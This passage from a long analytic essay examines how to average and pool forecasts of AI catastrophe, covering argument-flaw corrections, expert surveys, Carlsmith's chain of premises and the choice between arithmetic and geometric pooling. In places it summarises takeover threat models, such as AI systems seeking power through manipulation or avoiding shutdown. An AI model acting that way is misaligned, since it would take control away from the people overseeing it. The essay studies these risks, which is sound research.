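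Leaving "other" out is no safer, because it gives every unlisted model a prior probability of zero. Draper cites what the statistician Dennis Lindley called Cromwell's rule, that a possibility with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. A longer list of models helps only up to a point. For the oil forecasts, Draper averaged all ten models over all twelve scenarios and added his own allowance for error in each forecast. This gave a 98 per cent range for the 1986 price of $14 to $187 a barrel, far wider than the range from the reference scenario alone. The actual price, about $13, was still just below the wider range.

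Draper quotes another statistician, George Barnard, who advised that when we make a decision we have to act as if our list of models were complete, while staying alert to evidence that it is not. This is sensible for oil prices, because the forecaster can revise the list after a bad year. It is less helpful if the first sign of a missing model would be the catastrophe.

### The chance that the analysis is flawed

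Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put numbers on this problem for catastrophes that scientists have calculated to be extremely unlikely. A calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe if the argument behind it is sound. The total probability also includes the case where the argument is flawed:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A)

where X is the catastrophe, A means that the argument is sound and ¬A that it is not. This is an average of two models, one of which is "other".

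In their example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being seriously flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is also 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw alone contributes one in a million, so the total probability is about a thousand times the report's figure. Making the report's figure smaller would hardly change the total. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that a black hole from the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would cause a disaster. No human reasoning is reliable enough to support a total probability that low.

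Human error affects ordinary structures too. A structure that meets the JCSS's yearly target reliability index of 4.2 has a failure probability of about 1.3 in 100,000 per year, not counting human error. If one design in 1,000 contains a serious mistake, and such a design has a 1 in 100 chance of failing each year, mistakes add 1 in 100,000 to that probability. The true index is then about 4.1.

Ord and colleagues use retractions of scientific papers as a starting point for estimating how often arguments are flawed. One analysis of biomedical journals estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat this as a lower bound, because many flawed papers are never retracted. It is at best a rough guide for a collider safety report, which gets more checking than a typical medical paper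 but is also longer and harder to check.

They also divide possible flaws into errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody then knew about radioactive heating, which was a failure of theory. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 knew the relevant theory, but their model left out a reaction of lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

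The probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate, and the result depends almost entirely on it. Only this probability varies in the table. The report's figure of one in a billion and the 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw stay fixed.

| Probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Total probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
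| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

Ord and colleagues accept that we have very little idea how probable disaster would be if the LHC safety argument were flawed. They calculate how low this probability would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, and the argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15 per cent. They think assuming such a low figure without a substantive argument would be overly bold.

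A flawed argument provides no evidence about the risk, so it is reasonable to start with the probability we would have assigned without it, based on other evidence. For bridges, engineers can look at how often structures with known design errors have collapsed. Dropping a pencil could not plausibly destroy the world, and Ord and colleagues note that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. A collider falls between these two cases, since physicists have described mechanisms for a disaster but have no evidence that any of them is real.

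A safety argument can be flawed even when the risk is low. One safety study for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State put the risk of creating a destructive form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the study had counted the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would be around to observe a planet that had not survived. Ord and colleagues would have predicted a flaw in the argument, but Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected upper limit was lower than the original, at less than 1 in a trillion per year.

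Independent arguments are the best way to shrink the second term. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both fail is 1 in a million. The LHC safety analysis uses three arguments. Black holes should evaporate. If they did not, they should lose their electric charge only slowly, and charged ones made by cosmic rays would already have stopped inside the Earth. If they were stable and neutral, the survival of dense stars limits how fast they could grow. But such arguments usually share some physics. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error in what they share, adding more arguments cannot bring the chance of joint failure below that.

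Critics may object that an error could just as easily have made the calculated risk too high. Ord and colleagues reply that when the calculated figure is extremely low, almost any alternative is higher. This reply does not apply to larger probabilities, such as those in the debate about AI. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares warnings about AI with those before the Challenger launch, points out that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are "very far from tiny".

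Ord and colleagues say that their correction matters little for a risk of around 10 per cent, but this assumes that the argument is probably sound. Suppose the argument behind a 10 per cent forecast has a 30 per cent chance of being flawed, and the probability of catastrophe if it is flawed could be anything from 1 to 50 per cent. The total probability then lies between 7 and 22 per cent, and the forecaster cannot tell from the formula whether to raise or lower the original figure.

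## Whether forecasts of AI catastrophe are rival models

Field (2025) notes in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that researchers' estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe range from practically zero to 99 per cent. Bayesian model averaging (BMA) requires models that forecast the same event and assign probabilities to the same observations. Most forecasts of AI catastrophe fail to meet at least one of these requirements, so they can't be averaged the way Yang and colleagues averaged the timber models.

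### The event and the deadline

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Experts exchanged arguments with superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts), and both groups estimated the chances of various disasters. The tournament ended before ChatGPT appeared, so its figures are now mainly of historical interest. In 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues followed it up with a study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, in which 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI spent eight weeks examining each other's reasons.

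More recently, in February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk surveyed attendees, and 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety agreed to have their answers published. In May and June 2026, the institute surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes experts, superforecasters and members of the public, and published the results in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The table gives each group's median answer.

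| Respondents | Event | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | The same | 2100 | 3% |
| 11 sceptics, 2023 | AI causes extinction or the collapse of civilisation | 2100 | 0.12% |
| 11 concerned experts, 2023 | The same | 2100 | 20% |
| 59 AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | 25% |
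| Panel experts, May to June 2026 | An AI-related catastrophe kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| Panel experts, May to June 2026 | An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 2050 | 62% |

Averaging 3 per cent for extinction with 62 per cent for the smaller harm event gives 32.5 per cent, which is not the probability of any event. A single power grid failure could meet the smaller event's threshold of 50 deaths, and two people who agree on 62 per cent for that event may differ a hundredfold on extinction. Which group gives the higher estimate also depends on the event. In 2022 the AI experts' estimate of extinction risk was eight times the superforecasters', but in 2026 the panel's superforecasters gave the harm event a 70 per cent chance, higher than the experts did. The public's median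 was 35 per cent.

To turn a forecast of catastrophe into a forecast of extinction, we need the probability that a catastrophe ends in extinction, and forecasters disagree about that too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the tournament's medians for disasters from any cause by 2100. Experts put a catastrophe at 20 per cent and extinction at 6 per cent, while superforecasters put them at 9 and 1 per cent. So the experts expected roughly three catastrophes in ten to end in extinction, and the superforecasters roughly one in nine. The panel's 10 per cent for an AI-related catastrophe therefore becomes 3 per cent for extinction with the experts' ratio, or 1.1 per cent with the superforecasters'.

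A forecast of disempowerment is even harder to convert into a probability of extinction, because humans could permanently lose control of their future without anyone being killed. If a quarter of such losses of control ended in extinction, a 25 per cent probability of disempowerment would imply about a 6 per cent probability of extinction, but nobody has any frequencies from which to estimate that fraction.

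The 59 safety leaders did not agree on what they were forecasting. The question did not mention AI as the cause, and one respondent's estimate came mostly from dangers such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no humans like us existed. The mean of the 59 answers was 34 per cent, well above the median, partly because nine people answered 70 per cent or more. The spread reflects disagreement about both the world and the meaning of "disempowerment", and the two cannot be separated using the published numbers.

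By contrast, the tournament's definition of extinction left less room for interpretation. According to *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), the human population had to fall below 5,000, and AI counted as the cause if the disaster would have been extremely unlikely without AI's substantial involvement in the preceding year.

A forecast can depend as much on its deadline as on the event it covers. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked their two groups whether AI would have severe negative effects within a thousand years, including extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being. The sceptics' median was 30 per cent and the concerned group's was 40 per cent, whereas the two groups differed by a factor of more than 150 on the narrower event by 2100. The concerned participants expected most of the danger before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the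 thousand years, so no single rule for converting one deadline into another would work for both groups.

### From a bare number to a chain of premises

A forecaster who gives only a 25 per cent probability of catastrophe by 2100 has not assigned a probability to anything else that might happen in 2027 or 2030. Even if two such forecasters disagree completely, no observation short of the catastrophe itself could show which deserves more weight, unless they also say what they expect to see beforehand.

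*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is about AI systems that make plans, understand what they would gain by having power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power. Carlsmith breaks the route from such systems to catastrophe into six premises, each with a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Product so far |
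|---|---|---|
| Such systems are possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
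| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's chain of six probabilities has the same form as the National Academies' chain from an eroded O-ring to the loss of the shuttle. But Carlsmith had no past frequencies to draw on, and he calls all six numbers subjective and unstable.

Even so, the chain can be updated on observations more readily than a bare estimate of 5 per cent. Someone who now accepts the first two premises can set them to 100 per cent, which raises the probability of catastrophe to 9.9 per cent if the other four numbers stay the same. The fourth premise describes an event that people would notice, and the chain gives it a probability of 13.5 per cent. If it happened, the probability of catastrophe would rise to 38 per cent, and a rival forecast that had given the same damage a probability of 1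 per cent would lose much of its weight in the average.

The only date in the chain is 2070, however, so it doesn't give a probability of the damage occurring by 2030, and a few years without such damage are barely evidence for or against it. To make the chain usable for BMA, Carlsmith or someone else would have to add a range of dates for each premise and a rule for deciding whether it had come true. Carlsmith does not consider the premises precise enough for a prediction market. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches them to narrower claims, for example that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use. Researchers can test this kind of claim in a laboratory, but each forecaster would still have to state in advance how likely the result was.

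Carlsmith's total ranges from about 1 per cent with low values for every premise to about 40 per cent with high ones. The central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent depending on Carlsmith's mood and on which considerations came to mind, and by May 2022 it had risen above 10 per cent. Carlsmith also treats the total as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, since such a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false.

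A group of modellers later turned the chain into interactive software. Users can enter their own six numbers or choose those of the researchers who reviewed Carlsmith's report, a few of whom did not accept the six-way split. Users can also add broader considerations, such as how often past predictions of human extinction were wrong, and weight these against the chain. If the estimate is 5 per cent from the chain and 1 per cent from the broader considerations, a user who gives the chain three times as much weight gets 4 per cent, and one who weights both equally gets 3 per cent.

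This resembles BMA, except that the user chooses the weights and no data ever change them, so in the terms used for damage models they are prior weights. Workshop participants who discussed the software also doubted that $1 trillion of damage was a natural stage on the way to a takeover. An AI system might gain its power legally, or quietly through manipulation and economic pressure, without ever causing that damage, and anyone waiting for the damage would take its absence as reassurance.

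McCaslin and colleagues asked 21 experts and 3 superforecasters which events before 2100 would most change their estimates of extinction risk, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Forecasters then estimated the probability of an event and the probability of extinction if it happened. In one of the most informative events, AI systems would by 2030 be preventing substantial numbers of people from voting, moving freely or accessing their money. Eight superforecasters gave this an average probability of 16 per cent, and if it happened, their estimates of extinction risk would rise on average by a factor of 13. For a group of more worried experts, the factor was only 1.9.

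Seven superforecasters went further and gave a probability to each of the 16 combinations of four such events, two with a 2030 deadline and two with a 2050 deadline. Together their answers implied an extinction risk of 0.94 per cent. That risk would rise to about ten times that level if all four events happened and fall by more than two thirds if none did. These answers meet BMA's second condition because they give a probability to every combination that could occur.

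The worried experts did not forecast the combinations, so there are no rival forecasts to compare these with. They did answer single questions, but only four to six of them answered each one. We cannot simply multiply a forecaster's scores on several single questions, because the events are related. If AI systems try to avoid being shut down, for example, they probably also hoard resources.

### Sudden and accumulated catastrophe

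In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) draws the closest counterpart to the engineer's distinction between overload and accumulated damage. In a decisive catastrophe, an extremely powerful AI system abruptly destroys humanity or its prospects. In an accumulative one, many smaller disruptions weaken society over the years until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

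Kasirzadeh illustrates the second type with a scenario set in 2040. Faked evidence has ruined public debate, household devices are open to hackers, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, people no longer trust the institutions that might restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

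Miner's rule would describe this badly because it adds up separate pieces of damage, while the disruptions in the scenario make each other worse. The Canadian timber model is closer, since damage in it speeds up further damage. But societies in Kasirzadeh's sketch partly recover between shocks, and boards never recover in any of the three timber models.

A damage model needs a measured quantity, an equation for its growth and a level at which failure occurs. The accumulative hypothesis does not yet have any of these. Kasirzadeh leaves the critical thresholds to other work and says that building dynamic models and validating them on historical data is a major challenge. Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that the process is too complex to predict by arguing that this complexity is a reason to monitor thresholds and early warning signs. That is a fair defence of monitoring, but a modeller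 would still have to choose what to measure, estimate how fast it changes and describe the scatter, as engineers do with Paris's law.

Suppose someone did this, and the resulting model gave a 30 per cent chance that AI-enabled attacks would black out a large city before 2030, while a rival model, in which society stays robust, gave 10 per cent. A blackout would triple the odds in favour of the first model, and reaching 2030 without one would multiply them by 0.78. These are ordinary Bayes factors, and it would not matter that neither model was based on data from a civilisation's collapse.

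Decisive and accumulative catastrophe, however, are not themselves rival models. BMA assumes that exactly one model on the list is right, but both types of catastrophe could contribute to the total risk, just as a bridge can fail through overload or through fatigue and an engineer has to count both. If each type of AI catastrophe had a 5 per cent chance and the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be 9.75 per cent, but averaging them would give only 5 per cent. Carlsmith's total has the same limitation, since it leaves out every catastrophe that does not involve power-seeking AI. BMA should instead average over different accounts of the same risk, such as one model in which societies recover quickly from disruption and another in which they do not.

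### Forecasters who share their evidence

Agreement between two forecasters is stronger evidence if they reached their views separately. Suppose two people each put the probability of AI catastrophe at 1 per cent, read the same essay, and move to 5 per cent. Each has multiplied the odds of catastrophe by about 5.2. An analyst who treats the two forecasts as independent will apply that factor twice and get 22 per cent, although the evidence supports only 5 per cent.

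A simple average of the two forecasts would avoid this error and give 5 per cent. But if the average also included a forecast from a third person who had not read the essay, it would still count the essay twice. BMA double-counted in the same way when someone added a near-copy of a model to the list for the steel anchors.

Forecasts of AI catastrophe probably rely on shared evidence. The background material for the 2022 tournament listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5 per cent. One participant recalls that about an eighth of the group reused Carlsmith's chain with their own numbers. Rosenberg and colleagues found that one of the most informative questions for both of their groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Learning from well-informed colleagues is reasonable, but a hundred forecasters who do so provide fewer than a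 hundred independent sources of evidence.

A standard formula shows how quickly the value of extra forecasters disappears. If n forecasters have errors of the same size and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.2, the 59 safety leaders would be worth about 4.7 independent people, and with 0.5 they would be worth about two. Nobody knows the true correlation, because the errors will not be visible until the question resolves.

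The correlation may well be high, since certain opinions on AI risk tend to go together. Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief. In one, AI is a controllable tool, so people can switch off a system that misbehaves, and warnings of catastrophe are overstated. In the other, advanced AI is an agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. This suggests that many forecasters may represent only a few models. The clusters are loose, though. Field counted two beliefs as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25, so many people could hold some beliefs from each cluster.

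If there are only a few models, a model's weight should not depend on how many people hold it. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics and 11 concerned experts. If everyone had given their group's median forecast, the average would have been 10 per cent. Doubling the number of concerned experts would have raised it to 13 per cent, and doubling the number of sceptics instead would have lowered it to 7 per cent, without any new evidence about AI.

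Recruitment therefore affects the result much as prior weights do, but less visibly. The safety leaders were at a summit for people who already work on existential risk. About 42 per cent of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a major danger, compared with 9 per cent of its superforecasters. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied. Carlsmith says the friends and colleagues who discuss the subject with him are heavily selected for concern about it.

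The effect can be large even when the definition is the same. The tournament's median AI expert put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent. McCaslin and colleagues surveyed experts chosen for their concern, whose mean answer was 16.8 per cent. Part of the gap arises because a few high answers raise a mean more than a median, but most readers would take either number as the experts' view.

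### Can a person count as a model?

The best argument for treating a forecaster as a model is that BMA uses only the probabilities a model gave to each result beforehand, and a person can supply those as well as an equation can. Analysts could score someone who had answered fifty dated questions about AI in the same way as a model of steel anchors. People can also use knowledge that nobody has managed to write as an equation, such as how governments behave after an accident.

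BMA's way of dividing up uncertainty also applies to expert forecasts. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attribute about half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. These correspond to the two sums in the variance formula for BMA, and a median alone shows neither.

A thoughtful forecaster has usually done some averaging across models already. Someone who gives 10 per cent may be giving equal weight to an argument that implies 20 per cent and one that implies almost zero. If a second person gives 12 per cent for similar reasons, it makes little sense to ask for the probability that the first is right and the second wrong. They are using the same two models with slightly different weights, and we would learn more from examining those models than from comparing the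 two forecasts.

People's estimates are also less stable than those of equations. Between two surveys that McCaslin and colleagues ran several months apart, one superforecaster's estimate of extinction risk rose from 0.1 to 0.4 per cent and another's from 1 to 4.2 per cent, perhaps because of events in AI or because the exercise made them think harder. The wording of a question can have a much larger effect. When the institute asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, their median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5 per cent to about 1 in 15 million. Wording probably affects experts and superforecasters less, but the institute did not run the same test on them.

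Forecasters can change their minds and still be scored, as long as each forecast is recorded before the result. A more serious worry is that they may not respond to evidence as Bayes' rule requires. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the published account of the tournament, reports that neither experts nor superforecasters changed the other group's views much in four months, despite rewards for persuasive arguments. Karger and colleagues find this puzzling if the participants were Bayesian agents, but less so if they were looking for evidence to support their existing beliefs.

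Disagreement can persist without stubbornness, because two people who follow Bayes' rule perfectly will go on disagreeing if the evidence is about equally likely on both of their views. In the 2023 study, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, yet the answer to even one of the best questions resolving by 2030 would close only about 5 per cent of the gap between them on average. Unlike the concerned group, the sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, so the two groups may have been applying different models to the same facts.

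For these reasons it seems better to treat the arguments as the models and the forecasters as sources for the models' inputs. Field's two clusters would be a natural starting point. A few people from each cluster could write down their view as a chain or a tree, using the same definition of catastrophe and the same deadline, and give probabilities for the same list of events before 2030. The two resulting models would be easier to weight than 59 separate answers to a question about disempowerment.

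## Averaging probabilities or averaging odds

Bayesian model averaging (BMA) takes a weighted arithmetic mean of probabilities, which statisticians call a linear pool. People who combine forecasts often use the geometric mean of the odds, which is a logarithmic pool, or the median instead. The choice matters little when the forecasts are close together, but forecasts of AI catastrophe can differ a hundredfold or more.

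### One example, three answers

Suppose that three forecasters put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.1, 2 and 25 per cent. The arithmetic mean is 9.0 per cent and the median is 2 per cent. Converting each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), gives 0.0010, 0.0204 and 0.3333. The geometric mean of these odds, the cube root of their product, is 0.0190, which is equivalent to a probability of 1.9 per cent.

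With weights wₖ that add up to 1, the formula for the logarithmic pool is

p/(1 − p) = Πₖ [pₖ/(1 − pₖ)]^wₖ

The table changes one forecast at a time.

| Forecasts | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 2%, 25% | 9.0% | 1.9% | 2% |
| 0.001%, 2%, 25% | 9.0% | 0.4% | 2% |
| 0.1%, 2%, 50% | 17.4% | 2.7% | 2% |
| 0.1%, 5%, 25% | 10.0% | 2.5% | 5% |

The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the highest forecast, just as one pessimistic model can dominate a BMA estimate. The geometric mean is much more sensitive to the lowest forecast, and is zero if any forecaster answers zero. The median depends only on the middle forecast.

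### When exactly one source is right

The linear pool follows from the law of total probability if exactly one source is right and each weight is the probability that its source is the right one. Suppose three boxes contain 0.1, 2 and 25 per cent red balls, and someone picks a box at random and draws a ball from it. The chance of a red ball is 9.0 per cent. Over 10,000 repetitions of both steps, an insurer who pays for every red ball should expect about 903 claims, but would budget for only 186 using the geometric mean of the odds.

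The linear pool also keeps the probabilities of different events consistent. In an example from *Average probabilities, not log odds*, exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50 per cent and the other two 25 per cent. The arithmetic mean gives each event one third. The geometric mean of the odds gives each 32.5 per cent, for a total of 97.4 per cent. The median gives each 25 per cent, for a total of 75 per cent. An analyst can rescale the figures, but then the probability of the first event depends on whether anyone asked about the other two.

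The median does not follow from any law of probability. It is useful when a few answers may be typing errors, jokes or wild guesses, because it ignores how extreme they are. It works badly when opinion splits into two camps. If the 11 sceptics and 11 concerned experts in the 2023 study had all given their own group's median, the overall median would have been 0.12 per cent with one more sceptic and 20 per cent with one more concerned expert.

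### External Bayesianity

The logarithmic pool has a different justification, which is that it gives the same answer whether forecasters who interpret new evidence the same way update on it before or after pooling. Suppose the three forecasters see the result of a safety test and agree that this result is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not. Each of them triples the odds, which moves their forecasts to 0.3, 5.8 and 50 per cent. The geometric mean of these new odds gives a probability of 5.4 per cent. Pooling the original forecasts first and then tripling the pooled odds also gives 5.4 per cent. With the linear pool and fixed equal weights, the answer is 18.7 per cent if the forecasters update before pooling and 23.0 per cent if the analyst pools first.

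A pooling rule is externally Bayesian if it gives the same answer whether the group updates on new evidence before or after pooling. Genest, McConway and Schervish credit the term to Albert Madansky in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators* (1986). Genest had already proved in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* (1984) that, under certain regularity conditions, only the logarithmic pool has this property. A group that uses it responds to new evidence like one person following Bayes' rule.

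This argument against BMA is weaker than it seems, because BMA updates its weights. The most worried of the three forecasters gave the test result a higher probability than the others did, so this forecaster's weight should rise from one third to 0.42. When all three weights are updated this way, the linear pool gives 23.0 per cent in either order. External Bayesianity is therefore mainly an advantage when the weights have to stay fixed.

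The theorem also assumes that the group agrees on how strongly the evidence supports each conclusion. This is often false for AI risk. For example, one of McCaslin and colleagues' warning signs would have changed the superforecasters' estimates much more than the worried experts' estimates.

Neither pool is right if the forecasters hold separate pieces of evidence. Suppose two people start at 50 per cent, and independent evidence moves each of them to 25 per cent. Each person's evidence favours "no" by 3 to 1, so together it favours "no" by 9 to 1, and the combined probability should be 10 per cent. Both pools and the median give 25 per cent. If the two had started at 10 per cent and moved to 25, the right answer would be 50 per cent. Some analysts allow for separate evidence by extremising, or raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. This lowers any forecast that is already below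 50 per cent, so it would increase the error in the second case.

### The dispute over a default rule

The researcher Jaime Sevilla recommends the geometric mean of the odds as the default for combining forecasts. He cites its external Bayesianity and also argues that the arithmetic mean of the probabilities discards information from very confident forecasters. Suppose an outsider gives an event a probability of 10 per cent and a well-informed insider gives it 1 in 1,000. If the insider's estimate changes to 1 in 10,000, the arithmetic mean falls only from 5.05 to 5.0 per cent, while the probability implied by the geometric mean of the odds falls from 1.04 to 0.33 per cent.

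Sevilla also relies on forecasting records. In a study by Satopää and colleagues of 1,300 forecasters and 69 geopolitical questions, the geometric mean of the odds beat both the arithmetic mean and the median, and an extremised version did best. A later test used 847 resolved questions from the forecasting website Metaculus and gave more weight to recent forecasts. The average penalty (lower is better) was 0.370 for the geometric mean, 0.380 for the median and 0.392 for the arithmetic mean. Compared with the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean typically gave the actual outcome about 2 per cent more probability, for example 71.5 per cent instead of 70. Weighting recent forecasts more heavily mattered more than the choice of pool, since without it the geometric mean's penalty was 0.409.

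This is reasonable evidence for ordinary questions. But the Metaculus forecasts ran only from 1 to 99 per cent, so the test could not show how the rules perform when a forecaster gives a probability as low as 1 in 10,000.

Toby Ord, who co-wrote *Probing the Improbable*, objects that the geometric mean can lead to bad decisions. Suppose one option is worth 10 for certain and another is worth 500 with a probability that one expert puts at 10 per cent and a second at 0.1 per cent. The expected value of the second option is about 25 using the arithmetic mean and about 5 using the geometric mean. If the second expert had said one in a billion, someone using the geometric mean would reject the gamble even for a prize of 500,000, although the first expert gives it a 10 per cent chance. One reply is that a well-calibrated expert would not say one in a billion without overwhelming evidence. Ord answers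 that scientists often report such figures from a calculation without allowing for the chance that it is wrong.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* points out that one unreliable source can move an average of log odds by any amount, because log odds have no limits, whereas a probability must stay between 0 and 1. A reader's comment on that essay gives a case where the arithmetic mean fails. Nine people correctly put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million, and a tenth says 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean is about 1 in 100, which makes a cheap ticket look like a bargain, while the geometric mean is about 1 in 20 million. In this case we know the tenth person is wrong, so the sensible course is to leave that forecast out.

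Another of Ord's examples shows that it can be a mistake to pool probabilities before calculating the quantity of interest. Two experts put an institution's yearly chance of failure at 10 and 0.1 per cent. The arithmetic mean of 5.05 per cent implies an expected life of about 20 years, but the experts' own figures imply 10 and 1,000 years, which average 505. The order of these steps also matters for a structure's fifty-year failure probability, which is 99.5 per cent under the first figure and 4.9 per cent under the second. With equal weights, BMA gives 52 per cent, while averaging the yearly figures first gives 92 per cent.

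In Ord's third example, no kind of average gives the right answer. A dealer gives a jack, a queen and a king to three players, and the highest card wins. The first two players look at their own cards, and each puts the third player's chance of winning at 50 per cent. Neither can have the king, because a player holding it would have said zero, so the third player is certain to win. An analyst can work this out only by knowing what each forecaster saw.

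In 2024 the forecasting group Samotsvety used the logarithmic pool to combine six members' probabilities that AI would directly kill more than a million people in any single year of the next ten. The forecasts were 1, 2, 10, 16, 35 and 40 per cent. The group published 9.7 per cent, while the median was 13 per cent and the arithmetic mean 17.3 per cent. Leaving out the forecast of 1 per cent would have raised the pooled probability to 14.8 per cent.

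One member, a forecaster whose estimate swung between 0.2 and 20 per cent, suggested taking the geometric average of the two, about 2 per cent. That makes sense if the swings are noise in one person's judgement. If they happen because two incompatible arguments seem convincing on different days, the linear pool applies and gives about 10 per cent.

### "Dissolving" AI risk

The essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022) shows how much an estimate can depend on the averaging rule. It was an entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic organisation. The Fund put the probability of catastrophe at 15 per cent if someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as people across most tasks. The essay's headline estimate for a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AGI is 1.6 per cent.

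The author surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves at least somewhat expert. They answered six questions adapted from Carlsmith's chain, all assuming that someone had built AGI. A computer then picked a respondent at random separately for each question, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. The main estimate is the geometric mean of the odds of these 5,000 products.

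The same survey supports several other estimates.

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Average of the direct answers about catastrophe | 23.2% |
| Average answer to each question, multiplied together | 18.7% |
| Each person's six answers multiplied, then arithmetic mean | 17.3% |
| Each person's six answers multiplied, then geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |
| 5,000 shuffled products, arithmetic mean | 9.65% |
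| 5,000 shuffled products, geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |

The author argues that "means are misleading" when uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. In a chain of six steps, one very low answer makes the product tiny, and even an answer of 100 per cent at another step cannot offset it, because multiplying by 100 per cent leaves the product unchanged. Slightly more than half of the simulated products were therefore below 3 per cent, while about one in twenty was 50 per cent or higher. The author concludes that we probably live in a low-risk world and should spend more on finding out whether we do.

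That advice is sensible, since the best policy for a risk of 1 per cent may differ from the best policy for 50 per cent. But on the essay's own distribution, the probability of catastrophe is the arithmetic mean, 9.65 per cent, not 1.6 per cent. If 5 per cent of the possible worlds have a risk of at least 50 per cent, those worlds alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the probability. Expected harm is the probability of the catastrophe times its size, so it should be calculated from the arithmetic mean.

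The essay's method comes from a paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord about why we see no alien civilisations. In that problem, the mean number of civilisations can be a poor guide to whether there are any. If a coin toss had decided whether the universe contained ten billion other civilisations or none, the mean would be five billion, yet there would be an even chance of seeing none. The mean of a probability of catastrophe does not have this defect, because the probability is already about whether something happens.

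The estimate fell from 18.7 to 9.65 per cent because the averaging method changed, not because the answers were uncertain. The 18.7 per cent figure came from averaging each question's answers by their odds, which exaggerates high probabilities and shrinks low ones. Multiplying the six arithmetic means instead gives 9.74 per cent. When a computer draws the six answers independently, the mean of the products equals this figure, apart from sampling error, however widely the answers vary.

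Shuffling the answers is a separate problem because it ignores the correlation between each person's answers. Suppose one person answers 10 per cent to all six questions and another answers 99 per cent. Multiplying each person's answers gives one in a million and 94 per cent, with a mean of 47 per cent. After shuffling, the mean is 2.6 per cent, because most of the simulated forecasters now combine low answers to some questions with high answers to others. The author acknowledges that the method is "incredibly brittle" when answers are correlated. In this survey, keeping each person's answers together raises the arithmetic mean from 9.65 to 17.3 per cent.

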